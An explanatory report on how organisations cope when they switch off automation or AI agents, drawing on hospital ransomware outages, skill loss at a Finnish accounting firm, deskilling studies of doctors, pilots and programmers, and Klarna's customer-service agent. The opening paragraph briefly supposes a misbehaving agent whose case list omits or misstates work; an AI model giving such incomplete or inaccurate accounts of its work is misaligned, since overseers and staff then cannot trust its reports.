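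ICS-CERT also advised companies to plan on the assumption that a compromised control system is actively working against safe operation. This is good advice for a firm that stops an agent for misbehaving. If staff start work from the agent's list of open cases, they inherit whatever it left out or got wrong, so the firm needs a second source, such as the original emails or the bank's record of payments.

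### Hospitals without electronic records

Hospitals have "downtime procedures" for working on paper when the electronic records fail. The University of Vermont Medical Center had practised its procedures before ransomware struck on 28 October 2020, the date its president, Leffler (2023), gave Congress in *Written testimony*. Two days later the hospital performed only half of its planned operations and procedures, VTDigger (2020) reported. The electronic records were down for 28 days, and the attack cost the health system $65 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Harder than the pandemic, by far*.

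The drills had assumed an outage of 12 hours at most, according to Report on Patient Privacy (2022). In an outage that short, staff can write results on slips of paper and type them in the next day. After three weeks there are thousands of slips, and a doctor needs a filing system to find last Tuesday's blood test. Wojewoda said the laboratory had well-rehearsed downtime procedures, but none for a month-long outage.

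Many of the young doctors had never written an order on paper, so colleagues had to teach them. Staff at outpatient clinics did not know which patients would turn up on the Monday morning, just as staff at Hydro's plants could not tell who had ordered what.

Ascension, a large US hospital group, lost access to its electronic records after a cyberattack in May 2024 and announced on 14 June that it had restored them across its network. It had initially said its care teams were trained for such disruptions, but one staff member told KFF Health News he had received "no training" for the attack. Another interviewee said most emergency plans are built for outages of one to three days.

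Healthcare Dive reported from the group's annual filing that patient volumes at the same facilities fell by an average of 8 to 12 per cent in May and June. The records were unavailable for about 37 of those 61 days. If the whole loss fell within the outage, volumes were down by 13 to 20 per cent during it, so Ascension kept at least 80 per cent of its normal volume. These averages can hide much worse days at the start, and they do not measure how many mistakes staff made while working on paper.

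Returning to the computers also took work. Ascension warned patients that information from the outage might be temporarily unavailable because it still had to be added to the online portal. An insurer that settles claims by hand for six weeks would have to enter them all before a repaired agent could take over.

### Would an office cope as well?

How well organisations coped depended less on formal plans than on whether manual controls still existed, whether recent information was available outside the failed system, and whether anyone had worked manually before. The Ukrainian distributors had no plan for such an attack but restored power within hours, while Hydro and the Vermont hospital had practised for smaller incidents than the ones that hit them. Drills still have some value, but a 12-hour drill is weak evidence of how an organisation would manage in the third week of an outage.

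These cases are less reassuring about offices than about factories and hospital wards. On 12 April, when most of Hydro's production was at or near normal, billing, invoicing and reporting were still behind, and the company had to postpone its first-quarter results. Ascension also reported delays in checking patients' insurance, submitting claims and processing payments. Staff can press metal without knowing who ordered it, but they need that information to write an invoice. Most office agents do work similar to the administrative tasks that recovered slowly. Some of the delay may have occurred because managers reasonably left invoices until last, since a late invoice does less harm than an idle factory or an untreated patient.

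An office that switches off an agent is in one respect much better placed than Hydro was, because its email, telephones and customer records should still work. If the fault is not urgent, the office can also export the open cases, reopen accounts and wait for a quiet week before stopping the agent.

A firm that switches off its AI agents may be much worse off in one respect than Hydro and the hospitals, which lost their computers but kept their workforce. A doctor can learn to write a paper order in a morning because he or she already knows which drug to prescribe. An insurer that has let its claims team go has nobody who can learn so fast. Hydro's worst-hit division and the Vermont hospital were both at about half of normal on the third day. A firm that still has its former claims staff and working computers might do better than that, but one without the staff would probably do far worse.

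These organisations had to work manually, and they did things that few planners would have counted on. Hydro's British staff took orders by fax and WhatsApp and drew technical plans with pencils and rulers. If asked in February 2019 whether the company could survive for weeks without its computers, Hydro's managers might well have said no. Managers deciding whether to switch off a faulty agent may be too pessimistic in the same way, because they can put off finding out whether their organisation could cope without it.

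## Know-how that disappears unnoticed: an accounting firm removes its software

Managers can also be too optimistic about going back to manual work. In 2015 a Finnish company dropped a program that had automated part of its accounting, and expected its accountants to do that part by hand. The accountants still worked there and had spreadsheets and access to their clients' records, but they could not do the work properly because some had forgotten how and others had never learned.

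*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened at the firm. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) adds more interviews from the same company and a theory of why it happened. Penttinen told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating ...*, that organisations are reluctant to discuss their failures and that the team learned of this one from an accountant's passing remark. In the doctoral dissertation *Pulling the plug* (2018), Rinta-Kahila found little earlier research on what follows when an organisation abandons a system.

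AccComp, as the researchers call the company, had almost 1,000 employees and did the accounts of other businesses, including energy companies. For the 2018 paper, the team interviewed 16 people in 18 interviews between November 2016 and April 2017. Most of the 16 were AccComp accountants, and two worked for the company that sold the program. Only three had worked with both the old system and the new one, so the findings about lost skill rest mainly on their memories. Further interviews, the last of them in September 2020, brought the total to 25, and the later paper reports that four employees had experienced the loss themselves. The researchers had no test scores from before or after to compare.

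### What the program did

A fixed asset is something a business keeps and uses for years, such as a van, a building or a machine. Depreciation spreads its cost over those years, so a €30,000 van that lasts five years might count as a cost of €6,000 a year.

In Finland, a company's accounts and its tax return can treat the same asset differently. Suppose a company buys a van for €30,000 and records €6,000 of depreciation in its accounts each year, while the tax rules let it deduct a quarter of the van's remaining value each year. The tax deductions are €7,500 in the first year and €5,625 in the second, so after two years they exceed the depreciation in the accounts by a total of €1,125. After the third year, they fall short by €656. Accountants must track these differences, and if nobody adjusts for them, the mismatch builds up over the years and becomes hard to trace. The law changes often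 and the official guidance is thin, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the company bought a specialised program. (AccComp used it for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years according to the more detailed chronology in the 2023 paper.) An accountant typed in each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated both sets of figures and produced a report laid out like the tax agency's form. The supplier updated the program whenever the law changed. The reports also included answers to questions the tax agency was likely to ask, which one accountant pasted into replies.

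AccComp took some precautions. It appointed one accountant as the program's "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others. The program also had a help function that showed how it had calculated a figure. But only the key user had to attend the courses, and AccComp never assessed what the other accountants knew. They seldom opened the help function. An accountant the researchers call Amy often stopped listening during the internal training, because the program already took account of whatever she was supposed to learn.

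### Two years of missing entries

In 2015 AccComp's senior managers moved the company to a single standard accounting system to simplify its IT. They dropped the fixed-asset program, although it worked well. The new system had no equivalent function, so the accountants had to do the calculations in Excel. Rinta-Kahila says in Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* that the company assumed a fixed-asset accountant "should be able to do this" without the program. The program's key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards, taking much of the remaining expertise with them.

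Before the change, the accountants had said what they wanted from the new system. The company disregarded some of their requests, but the accountants also couldn't list everything the old program did. Amy said they had not known that it carried out certain steps, or that those steps were necessary. One of these was allocating the depreciation differences to the assets. The people choosing the new system's functions had left it out as a "luxury feature", and none of the accountants did it by hand.

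According to the 2018 paper, nobody had allocated the differences for two years by the time the accountants noticed that the balance sheets did not match. In the 2023 paper, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches some months after the changeover. Both versions could be true if the missing entries covered two financial years. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. The accountants pleaded for an automatic function in the new system, but their managers at first refused because they thought this knowledge belonged with the accountants.

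AccComp kept delivering accounts throughout. Its human fallback capacity was enough to handle the volume of work, but the quality fell short, and its managers did not realise this until the errors came to light. A firm that judges a return to manual work only by whether it meets its deadlines could make the same mistake.

### One accountant forgot and another never learned

Sue, an accountant, did fixed-asset accounting by hand before 2008 but lost the skill while using the program. Amy joined the firm at about the time it adopted the program and never fully learned to do the work by hand. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls these two problems "deskilling" and "never-skilling", terms it credits to Berzin and Topol.

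Sue and Amy were both fixed-asset accountants with years of service, but Sue had existing knowledge to refresh, while Amy needed someone to teach her. A staff list would not have shown this difference. If everyone on a team is in Amy's position, the firm has to bring in a teacher from outside.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper about medical training, argues that deskilling is in principle the easiest such problem to repair, because people only need to resume practising. It also calls deskilling the most visible, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. But Sue's loss was invisible because AccComp never assessed anyone without the program. Practice alone would not have been enough for her either, because Finnish rules change almost every year. Even if she had remembered everything from 2008, her knowledge would have been seven years out of date.

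As staff turn over, a growing share of the team will never have learned the manual work. If a team of 200 loses 3 per cent of its people each month and the firm replaces them all, only about 15 of the original 200 will remain after seven years. The true number would probably be higher, since newcomers tend to leave more often than long-serving staff, but most of the team would still have known only the automated version of the job. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users of AI agents may likewise never develop the basic knowledge they would need to take over.

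### How AccComp relearned the work

The accountants began by studying the tax rules and the old program's manual. They could still open the program offline and see past figures for long-standing clients. They copied the program's tax form into Excel, worked out how it had reached its results, and checked their own calculations against the stored figures. They also solved problems together and wrote new manuals, which could later help train newcomers.

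This was enough for some of the simpler cases. AccComp also ran workshops on example cases and sent its accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, which were now compulsory. For the hardest cases it paid consultants from the program's supplier, who traced the missing depreciation differences and produced correct tax reports.

By mid-2017, about two years after AccComp dropped the program, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The relearning took less than two years, because for part of that time nobody knew the skills had been lost. Relearning also changed people's jobs. Fixed-asset work had been a sideline for Sue, but it now took up most of her time, and she saw this as a change for the worse.

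The case supports Frimpong's argument that lost ability does not come back on its own, but also shows that people can recover it with effort. AccComp's accountants had unusually good help, since they could still open the old program and its supplier was willing to advise a former customer.

### Why nobody noticed

Latent skill loss is loss of skill that nobody notices while the automation works. At AccComp, the usual signs of quality had all improved. The program rarely made mistakes, the accountants heard less from the tax agency, and they had more time for other work. They had no reason to doubt their skills because they never had to try the tasks they could no longer do. Penttinen told Athow that the system was in a way "too perfect", which recalls Bainbridge's point that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training.

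Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss using a model with four feedback loops. It builds on an idea from management theory called "shifting the burden", in which a quick remedy for a symptom gets in the way of a slower cure. For example, coffee makes it easier for someone who is always tired to put off getting more sleep. At AccComp, the symptom was laborious fixed-asset accounting.

The researchers call the slow remedy the mindfulness loop. A laborious task makes people pay attention. They stay aware of each step, keep their competence up to date and check the results. Over time they become more skilled, and the task becomes less laborious.

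Software eases the burden much sooner, through the reliance loop. The more laborious the task, the more of it people hand to the software, which leaves them with less work. Both this loop and the mindfulness loop are "balancing" because they push the burden back down.

Reliance also sets off the individual skill-erosion loop. When software keeps producing correct results, people become complacent. They lose track of what it is doing, stop following changes in the law and send off its reports without checking them. As their skill declines, the task becomes harder to do by hand, which gives them another reason to rely on the software and makes the loop "reinforcing".

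The organisational skill-erosion loop works similarly, through managers. Automation frees staff for other tasks, so the firm performs better and its managers see no reason to pay for skills that nobody seems to need. They stop insisting on training, staff attend less to the task, and their skill declines further. Outside pressure can counteract this. For example, society expects a hospital's staff to stay competent even if its managers have grown complacent.

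According to the model, a help function may do harm as well as good. People can use it to learn what the software is doing, but knowing that they can look up the explanation whenever they need it also reassures them, so they may never do so.

The model plausibly interprets the interviews, but it has no numbers, so a firm cannot use it to estimate how quickly its staff will lose a skill or how much training would prevent that. The researchers presented it to four practitioners at two other accounting firms, who found it relevant and useful. That is some reassurance, although people can find a wrong model convincing. AccComp had also concentrated its expertise in one person, who resigned, and this is a simpler explanation for part of the damage. If that key user had stayed, AccComp might have caught the missing allocations much sooner, however much the others had forgotten.

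### Would removing an AI agent be easier or harder?

One company's experience cannot show how common latent skill loss is, but Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, found signs of something similar in cancer care. They studied a North American hospital group during its first year of using an AI system to plan radiation treatment, working with 42 clinicians, physicists and administrators. Planning became 15 per cent faster, the plans scored better, and staff said they felt more confident. But within months, some said that their intuition was "rusting", or that they accepted the AI's suggestions without knowing the reason for them.

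The hospitals kept the system, and the evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked, so the study doesn't show how well the clinicians would have managed without the system. Their loss was also less hidden than AccComp's, because some of the clinicians noticed it themselves, although it didn't show in the performance figures.

AccComp's program was much simpler than an AI agent. Rinta-Kahila points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that it followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. This made it easier to replace, because the accountants could work backwards from its stored results to its method. An agent that decides on refunds by weighing a customer's history against the wording of a complaint leaves no formula to copy into Excel. A firm could ask a model to explain the agent's past decisions,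 but the explanation might not match how the agent made them.

An agent that makes mistakes may preserve staff's skills better than AccComp's nearly flawless program did, because correcting it gives them some practice. They will get less practice as agents improve. Joona Ruissalo, another of the researchers, told Athow that a prompt that has worked for a long time can stop working when the supplier changes the underlying model. Staff might then need their old skills at short notice, even though nobody had decided to remove the agent.

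AccComp also still had its accountants, unlike a firm that has replaced a whole team with an agent. The accountants had kept doing the rest of their jobs while the program was in use. When an agent takes over an entire job, the people who used to do it get little related practice, even if they stay with the firm.

AccComp's errors went unnoticed for months, but the consultants could still correct them. In customer service, customers complain about bad answers within hours, so a firm that switched off its agent would discover the lost skill much sooner but have much less time to relearn the work before customers suffered.

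AccComp's managers did not know that the firm had lost know-how, so the loss did not stop them from removing the program. Unnoticed skill loss can therefore make a firm too willing to switch an agent off, at least the first time. After a bad experience, its managers may be much more reluctant to try again. AccComp's managers never had to weigh the risk of removing the program against the harm from a faulty system, because their program worked.

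The accountants' manager would rather have kept the program. He was glad that his team understood the work again, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues quote him as saying that profit margins in outsourced accounting are so thin that "automation is the way to go". He may well be right, since seven years of saved labour could easily have been worth more than the cost of relearning, though neither paper gives figures for the savings or the cost. The accountants also wanted the program back, because it had spared them tedious work. If an AI agent turns out to be faulty, some of the pressure to leave it on may come from the people who would have to do its work.

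## How fast skills fade and return

AccComp's accountants needed less than two years to relearn work they had left to a program for about seven years. Nobody knows how quickly they lost the skill, because nobody tested them during those years. Skills fade and return at separate rates, and a firm needs to know both. If clerks lose a skill within three months of an agent taking over, they soon can't serve as the fallback the firm has planned on, but this matters much less if they can regain the skill in a fortnight.

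Researchers have studied how skills fade far more than how they return. Some of the best-known studies of AI and skill tested people who had never had the skill, so these studies can't show how fast anyone loses it.

### Endoscopists with the AI turned off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the AI only on some dates, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell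 from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had the skill before the study, which measured some kind of loss. But they probably had not forgotten how to find adenomas, because they were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused when it was off. Inattention might be much quicker to correct than a forgotten skill.

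The AI may not have caused the whole drop, or even most of it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for every way the new patients might have differed. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as would be expected if their earlier rates had been high partly by chance.

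Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before they started using it. Relying on the AI may have weakened their own detection more than its markings helped, but a change in the patients or the workload would produce the same pattern. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

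The Polish study ended while the AI was still in use, so it did not measure recovery. In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

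| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it. The less experienced doctors appear to have improved, but the improvement almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Before the AI, three of these doctors had found polyps less often than the rest, and they did few examinations after it, which raised the group's average.

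Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may wear off once the AI is gone. Their trial can't confirm this because they did not test the doctors unaided during the AI period, so the doctors' skill may have dipped and recovered, or never dipped. The trial was also small enough that its margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent among the experienced doctors. It is still the most direct evidence on recovery, and it is mildly reassuring about people who use AI for some months while continuing to do the job themselves, but an agent that takes over a whole task leaves people much less practice than these doctors had.

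### Pilots without their navigation computer

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and they lose some skills more readily than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying time, in a simulator and took away parts of the automation.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. Flying the arrival without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer, they missed only one of 48 course assignments and seven of 48 speed assignments, compared with four missed speed assignments when the autopilot was flying. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all of these aids off.

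The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking parts of the job. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one finished without a significant error. All but one still knew how to tune and follow the old radio beacons. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what came next. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six took the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. When the researchers secretly made an altimeter faulty, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still followed its readings away from their assigned altitude.

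Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots navigated earlier in their careers, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. Every pilot reported thorough early training in the old navigation methods and none had practised them recently, which makes skill loss a likely explanation for their mistakes. But some may always have made them at an unfamiliar airport. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, perhaps because they had stopped following what the computer was doing, or because people who daydream are worse navigators.

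Casner and colleagues summarise an older experiment that did measure loss directly. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that they had trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them from flying and tested them again after four months. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone by sight, but loses the right to fly on instruments after only six months.

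Most office work that AI agents do resembles the pilots' navigation more than their hand-flying. A claims clerk who returns after a year will still type quickly and find the right screens, but may forget which claims need a second opinion or lose track of who is waiting for what. Nobody retested the pilots after a few weeks of practice, so neither experiment shows how fast these skills return.

### Programmers who never learned the skill

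In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so the result goes against its commercial interest.

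How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six groups by their pattern of use. People who asked for explanations, or who had the AI write code and then worked to understand it, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. Those who left most of the thinking to the AI averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. But each group was small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the keener learners may simply have asked more questions.

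Trio was new to the participants, so the trial measured how well they learned a skill rather than whether they lost one. It is evidence about people like Amy at AccComp, who joined after the program arrived, but not about people like Sue, who once knew the work. InfoQ (2026) reports a similar criticism from the programmer Tom Smykowski, who said the trial shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. The trial also covered less than an hour's work, and the researchers told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which may have discouraged the AI group from stopping to learn.

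Larger trials suggest that the result depends on what the AI does. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 school mathematics students. Compared with the other students, those with an ordinary AI tutor did 48 per cent better on practice problems but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided this loss. In another trial, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved substantially. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), a Polish study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors.

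A firm can't easily tell from finished work which of its staff are learning. Two people can produce the same work with AI and differ in what they have learned, as Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 competitive programmers.

### What an idle shipyard forgets

A team also knows things that no single member does, such as who can settle an awkward case and which jobs to do first. Researchers have tried to measure how fast organisations lose such knowledge from changes in their productivity. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, used production records for Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War.

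A yard gets faster as it builds more ships. The usual way to measure its experience is to add up every ship it has ever built, which assumes that it never forgets. The alternative is a stock of knowledge that leaks:

*K*(*t*) = *λK*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t* − 1)

*K*(*t*) is the stock this month, *q*(*t* − 1) is last month's output, and *λ* is the share of last month's stock that the yard retains. If *λ* is 1, the yard loses nothing and *K* is the total number of ships built. Argote and colleagues found that knowledge was lost quickly, with a monthly *λ* of around 0.75.

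Suppose a yard builds ten ships a month and loses a quarter of its experience each month. Its stock of experience, measured in ships, settles at 40, where the monthly loss equals the ten ships added. If the yard then stops building, the stock falls to 30 after one month and about seven after six. After a year it is 40 × 0.75¹² ≈ 1.3, or about 3 per cent of what it was.

In this equation, knowledge returns at the same rate as it fades. If the yard went back to building ten ships a month, it would regain a quarter of the stock still missing each month, and more than 80 per cent of the original loss within six months. A real yard would take longer, since a workforce out of practice could not build ten ships in its first month.

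A yard that loses 97 per cent of its stock of knowledge loses a smaller share of its output. If each halving of knowledge raises the labour needed per ship by a quarter, a typical assumption, the idle yard would need about three times as much labour per ship as before. That would be expensive, but the yard could still build ships. The 97 per cent figure for a whole idle year is an extrapolation, because Argote and colleagues estimated *λ* from yards that were producing.

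Their estimate may be much too low. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to original records in the US National Archives and found much slower forgetting. Production data for American tanks and armoured personnel carriers give little support to the idea that such knowledge leaks at all. Small differences in *λ* add up over a year:

| Share retained each month (*λ*) | Share left after a year without production |
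|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 28% |
| 0.95 | 54% |
| 0.99 | 89% |

Customer service and claims handling are more like running a pizza shop than building ships. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania for a year and a half. They found that stores cut their costs as they gained experience, but that this knowledge also faded. Rapid forgetting is therefore not limited to wartime shipbuilding, but there is no reliable value of *λ* for an office.

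For a firm with an AI agent, *q* should be the work that people still do. If an agent takes over 80 per cent of the contacts, the firm's stock of human knowledge eventually settles at a fifth of its old level, whatever the value of *λ*. But the equation gives the same result whether 40 people answer contacts all week or 200 people do so one day in five. The firm with 200 people would find it much easier to switch the agent off.

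### A model in which lost skill barely returns

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, proposed a more alarming model in March 2026. In their version, people who have lost nearly all of a skill regain it very slowly. *H* is human skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. Skill changes at this rate:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

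The part before the minus sign represents learning, and *α* sets its speed. People learn only from work they still do (1 − *D*), and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − *H*). They also learn in proportion to the skill they already have, much as a student needs algebra to learn calculus. The small number *ε*, normally 0.01, allows someone with no skill to start learning through teaching. The part after the minus sign represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

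Suppose people have lost the skill completely and a firm then removes the AI, so that *D* is 0. With the paper's *α* of 0.05, they begin learning at a rate of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per unit of time. People with half of full skill learn at 0.05 × 0.51 × 0.5 ≈ 0.013, about 25 times as fast. Solving the equation shows that people starting from nothing take about 50 units of time to reach a tenth of full skill and 92 to reach half.

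The model does not set the length of a unit. If it is a week, 92 units is less than two years, and if it is a month, nearly eight. Park and colleagues give 2,000 units for this same climb and write that a society might need centuries to recover. They seem to get the larger figure by assuming that people never learn faster than they did at the start, which contradicts the equation. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 78 units, falling to 28 if *ε* is 0.25. That is more hopeful for firms, since people who remember some of the job, or have a good teacher, would start with a higher *ε*.

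A second equation governs delegation:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*C* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

*C* is the AI's capability compared with an expert's. (Park and colleagues call it *K*, but it is unrelated to the stock of knowledge.) People delegate more when the AI is better at the work than they are, and when the group's average delegation, *D̄*, is higher. The constants *γ* and *δ* set the strength of these two effects. Delegation erodes skill, which widens the gap between person and AI and encourages further delegation.

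The two equations have two stable outcomes. In one, people keep full skill and delegate nothing, and in the other they delegate everything and have no skill left. Which outcome a group reaches depends on where it starts. As the AI improves, fewer starting points lead to the first outcome, and when *C* reaches 1 none do.

The paper's much lower threshold of about 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people whose skill and delegation also vary at random. This variation can push people past the tipping point early. Near this threshold, a small improvement in the AI causes a large loss of human skill. Average skill ends above 0.80 when *C* is below 0.80, but at 0.59 when *C* is 0.85 and at 0.16 when *C* is 0.90.

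Park and colleagues estimate *C* by dividing AI scores on four professional tests by human scores, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023. Current models are far better, so by this measure AI passed the threshold years ago. But a high bar exam score doesn't measure how much of their work a law firm's lawyers will hand over to AI, and the firm can also limit delegation by policy.

In the simulation, people lose the most skill when the AI is most reliable. With *C* at 0.9, average skill ends at 0.13 if the AI never fails, but at 0.35 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time, because people must then do the work themselves. This is a numerical example of Bainbridge's irony, though the model counts only the practice people get from a failure, not the harm it causes. A firm could get the same practice from planned sessions without AI, which also help in the simulation.

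Little of this has been properly tested. Park and colleagues call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". In each of four fields, they adjusted one number, the rate of forgetting, to fit one observation, so a match was guaranteed. One of the four observations is the fall in the Polish detection rate, which they attribute entirely to AI. For pilots, they treat a 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent loss of skill. That percentage matches the six in 16 of Casner's pilots who flew the wrong heading, but those pilots had no earlier test results to compare with.

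The model's broadest test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fits these scores well with only three adjustable numbers, but the test uses internet use as a stand-in for delegation, and the pandemic and changes in teaching may explain part of the decline. The model's most worrying prediction is about people who lose a skill almost completely and then try to regain it, and none of the data covers such people.

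AccComp's recovery is some evidence that a firm can escape the trap, though outsiders who had kept the skill helped the company. The model has no outsiders, so it describes a whole society better than a single firm that can hire them.

### Weeks for some work, years for other work

Nobody seems to have measured how long office staff take to regain their skill at a task after an AI agent has been doing it, so any estimate is an inference from evidence about doctors, pilots, accountants and shipyards.

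Skills should return fastest in people who once did the work well, stopped within the past year or so, and would handle many similar cases a day. Each of the insurer's ten clerks would settle 400 windscreen claims in the first fortnight. With that much practice and an up-to-date manual, they would probably be close to their old speed within a few weeks. Going by the pilots, they would need most help at first with remembering steps and spotting odd cases, so a checklist would be useful. Recovery should be similar for refunds, password problems and routine invoices.

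Skilled people will probably need months to regain their skills if the rules have changed since they last did the work, or if the work comes up rarely. An accountant who prepares year-end tax calculations, for example, gets one real attempt a year, although they can practise on old cases.

Recovery could take years where the staff never learned the work, nobody in the firm can teach it, and mistakes take a long time to discover. An underwriter who prices factory insurance may wait several years to find out whether the price was too low. Research that Pedersen and colleagues cite suggests that trainee endoscopists need several hundred colonoscopies before they detect adenomas adequately, even with supervisors beside them. Kumar's trial suggests that AI tutors may shorten such training, and a firm that switches off a faulty agent can still use other AI to teach its staff.

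A firm can also avoid most of the wait by hiring people who already have the skill, as long as other firms still employ and train them. If every insurer hands the underwriting of factories to AI agents and stops taking on juniors, the experienced underwriters will eventually retire, and any insurer that wants to go back to human underwriting will have to start with novices.

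## What Klarna reversed in 2025 and what it kept

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, is probably the best-known example of a firm that went back to people after giving their work to an AI agent. Its own statements describe a much smaller change than the popular account, in which it sacked 700 customer service staff in 2024, found that the AI was not good enough and had to hire people again a year later. The 700 were never Klarna's employees, it did not switch the agent off, and the new hiring began with two people.

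### The launch in 2024

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, and many of the questions it receives are simple, such as whether a payment has gone through. In early 2024 it introduced an AI agent, built with OpenAI's technology, to answer them. After a month, Klarna announced that the agent had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats. According to the announcement, the agent did as much work as 700 full-time employees, and customers were as satisfied with it as with people. They also solved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and sent 25 per cent fewer repeat inquiries.

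Klarna had reasons to make the agent sound impressive. Hogg (2024), in *Now it says its chatbot does the work of 700 full-time staff*, pointed out that the company had begun 2023 with steep losses and was reportedly considering a stock market listing. Klarna also expected the agent to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

### The 700 worked for contractors

Soon after the launch, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained that the company employed no customer service staff of its own. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, he said it bought the service from large outside suppliers, and that the number of their staff it needed had fallen from an average of 3,000 to a little more than 2,000. The 700 were therefore contractors' posts that Klarna stopped paying for.

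Klarna did lay off about 800 of its own employees in 2022, after investors became less willing to fund companies like it. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that none of them worked in customer service and that people had confused the layoffs with the introduction of the AI agent. In November 2025, CX Dive (2025), a trade publication about customer service, still wrote that Klarna had "laid off workers" when it introduced the agent.

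The contractors' staff may still have suffered. According to CX Dive, Siemiatkowski said on a podcast in February 2026 that they had moved to other work and that "nobody lost their job". But they worked for other companies, so he may not know what happened to each of them. Investors evidently expected call centres to lose business, since shares in Teleperformance, a large call-centre company, fell sharply after Klarna's announcement.

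Klarna's own workforce also shrank, mostly because it stopped replacing people who left. It had 5,527 employees in December 2022 and 3,422 two years later, according to *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025). *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) reports fewer than 3,000 by February 2026, and Morningstar's *Klarna Group PLC* lists 2,831. More than a third of the fall from an earlier peak of more than 7,000 had happened by the end of 2022, over a year before the agent answered its first customer, though some accounts credit AI with the whole fall.

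These headcounts all exclude the contractors' staff, who did the work the agent took over, so the figures are a poor guide to whether Klarna could answer its customers without the agent.

### What Klarna announced in May 2025

Siemiatkowski announced the change in an interview with Bloomberg, which The Star published on 8 May in *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised its customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to know there would "be always a human if you want".

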